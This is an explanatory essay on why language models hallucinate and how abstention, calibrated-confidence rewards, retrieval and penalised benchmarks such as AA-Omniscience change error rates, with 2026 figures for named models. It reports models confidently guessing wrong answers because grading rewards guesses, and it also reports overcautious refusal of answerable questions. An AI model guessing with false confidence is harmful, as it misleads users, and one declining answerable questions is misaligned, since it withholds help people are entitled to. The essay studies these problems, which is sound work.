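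Abstention can make a model less useful. The consistency check lowered Grok 4's rate of right answers by 13 points, and someone looking for ideas might prefer a few mistakes. Kalai and colleagues say the right penalty for mistakes depends on the use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. That is a reason to vary the threshold, and they recommend testing models at several levels.

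The rule discourages models from refusing too much, because a model that declines a question it is 95% likely to get right gives up an expected 0.80 points when t is 0.75. But if the model estimates p poorly, a higher penalty will make it decline more questions that it could have answered. Nguyen and colleagues found this trade-off when they strengthened the components that promote abstention.

The problem is harder to handle in long answers, where a model can avoid errors by saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested a penalty for answers that contained few claims. This could make answers longer late in training, but less accurate. Other penalties, including one based on how often an answer won in comparisons, made training more stable but answers shorter.

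Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty, much as the model trained with an explicit refusal instruction stopped refusing when that instruction was left out. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves no room for a reply such as "I would guess", which may be more useful than an abstention.

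Some graders have begun to count false answers against a model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, based 10% of its main index on factual accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucination. The company also has a version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading, that lets models decline multiple-choice questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

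Instead of choosing between an answer and an abstention, a model can give an answer along with the probability that it is right. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which concerns training models to reason about their uncertainty. Suppose that the model states a confidence q, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward for reinforcement learning is:

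reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to:

p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. That reward also rises with p, so training still favors answers that are more likely to be correct. A model that gave a random birthday with 95% confidence would lose about 0.90 points on average, while one that gave it with a confidence of 1/365 would average almost exactly zero. Right-or-wrong grading would give both responses the same score.

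Such a reward can teach a model to report information about its errors, but the model needs a source for that information. If its hidden states contained no validity signal, the model could do no better than state its average accuracy, perhaps adjusted for the type of question. If training produced different, accurate confidence levels for equally obscure questions of the same type, that would be strong evidence against the validity claim.

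Users might not want to read these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of Kalai's birthday. An application could instead hide the number and replace any answer below a chosen confidence level with "I don't know".

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Most reasoning models were trained partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If that training rewards only a correct final answer, the incentive argument implies that it will make models worse at abstaining.

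Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary details or relied on a false premise, and others were subjective or depended on outdated information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, and the decline also appeared in maths and science, which reasoning models train on most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

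Reasoning models corrected planted errors better than ordinary models did in Tsui's experiments, so they probably don't fail to abstain because of a general inability to detect problems. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't. This fits both the unused-signal explanation and the incentive explanation, because a reward for final answers doesn't train the model to act on that representation.

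Another cause may be that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to fill in a missing detail with an assumption and then solve the resulting problem. The 24% is an average for models from 2025 and earlier, and developers can change what they reward. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking, also a reasoning model, abstained somewhat more often than o3 on the same benchmark.

### Supplying documents

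Many assistants use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval addresses the statistical cause of hallucination, because a birthday that appeared once or never in the training text may be easy to find in a search. Supplied facts can also help when a model has trouble recalling what it knows, as they did in the test of paired scientists.

Retrieval leaves several kinds of error in place:

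- **The search finds nothing useful.** Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in this case. Some questions also have no answer in any document.
- **The model miscalculates.** DeepSeek-V3 had the word "DEEPSEEK" in front of it and still miscounted the Ds.
- **The document is wrong.** False background information in the prompt made the models in *PHRBench* less accurate.
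- **The model declines anyway.** Nguyen and colleagues' models leaned towards declining some questions whose answers were in the supplied passage.

When a search finds nothing useful, a model may still answer, partly because of how it was trained. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, earlier methods generally trained models with helpful documents and correct answers. Such training includes no examples of declining to answer when the documents don't help. The researchers therefore added cases in which neither the model nor its documents could supply the answer, and trained the model to refuse in those cases.

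### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few large tests that penalise wrong answers. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score at launch, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

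The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which differs from the share of all answers that are false:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that aren't correct

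When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21), more often than it abstains or answers partially. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives similar rates for OpenAI's newest models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it makes no more false statements. If it answers 50 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, its rate is 20 out of the 50 it didn't answer correctly, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%. So neither the net score nor the hallucination rate alone can show whether a model improved by learning more or by abstaining better.

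The gains for Anthropic's models came mainly from knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 to its accuracy, not a low hallucination rate, although an older model, Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the questions in its place. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, even though it answered more often when uncertain and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

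Claude Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, but Anthropic reports that its net score was slightly lower. If the two models had about the same knowledge, the extra answers must have been right slightly less than half the time. Mythos 5 would then have been abstaining on questions where a guess had close to a 50% chance of being right, as it should under a 50% confidence threshold.

OpenAI's largest recent improvement came mostly from abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, while accuracy rose by four points. If Sol answered 60% of the questions correctly, its wrong answers would be 92% of the remaining 40%, or about 37% of all responses. Astra's would be 51% of the remaining 36%, or about 18%. The gain in accuracy would account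 for less than four points of that 18-point fall. The rest would come from Astra abstaining or giving only a partial answer where Sol answered wrongly.

The change also seems to have been selective, because Astra would have lost many right answers by abstaining at random. But Astra may have abstained on some questions it would have gotten right and made up for them with new knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have gotten worse since then, because that figure comes from the newer and harder set of questions.

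Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Artificial Analysis gives both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current test. A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest, at 8%. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored at most 64 and can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

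Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 scores higher when the penalty is one point. With the three-point penalty for a threshold of 75%, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would match that if it answered just 49% of the questions correctly.
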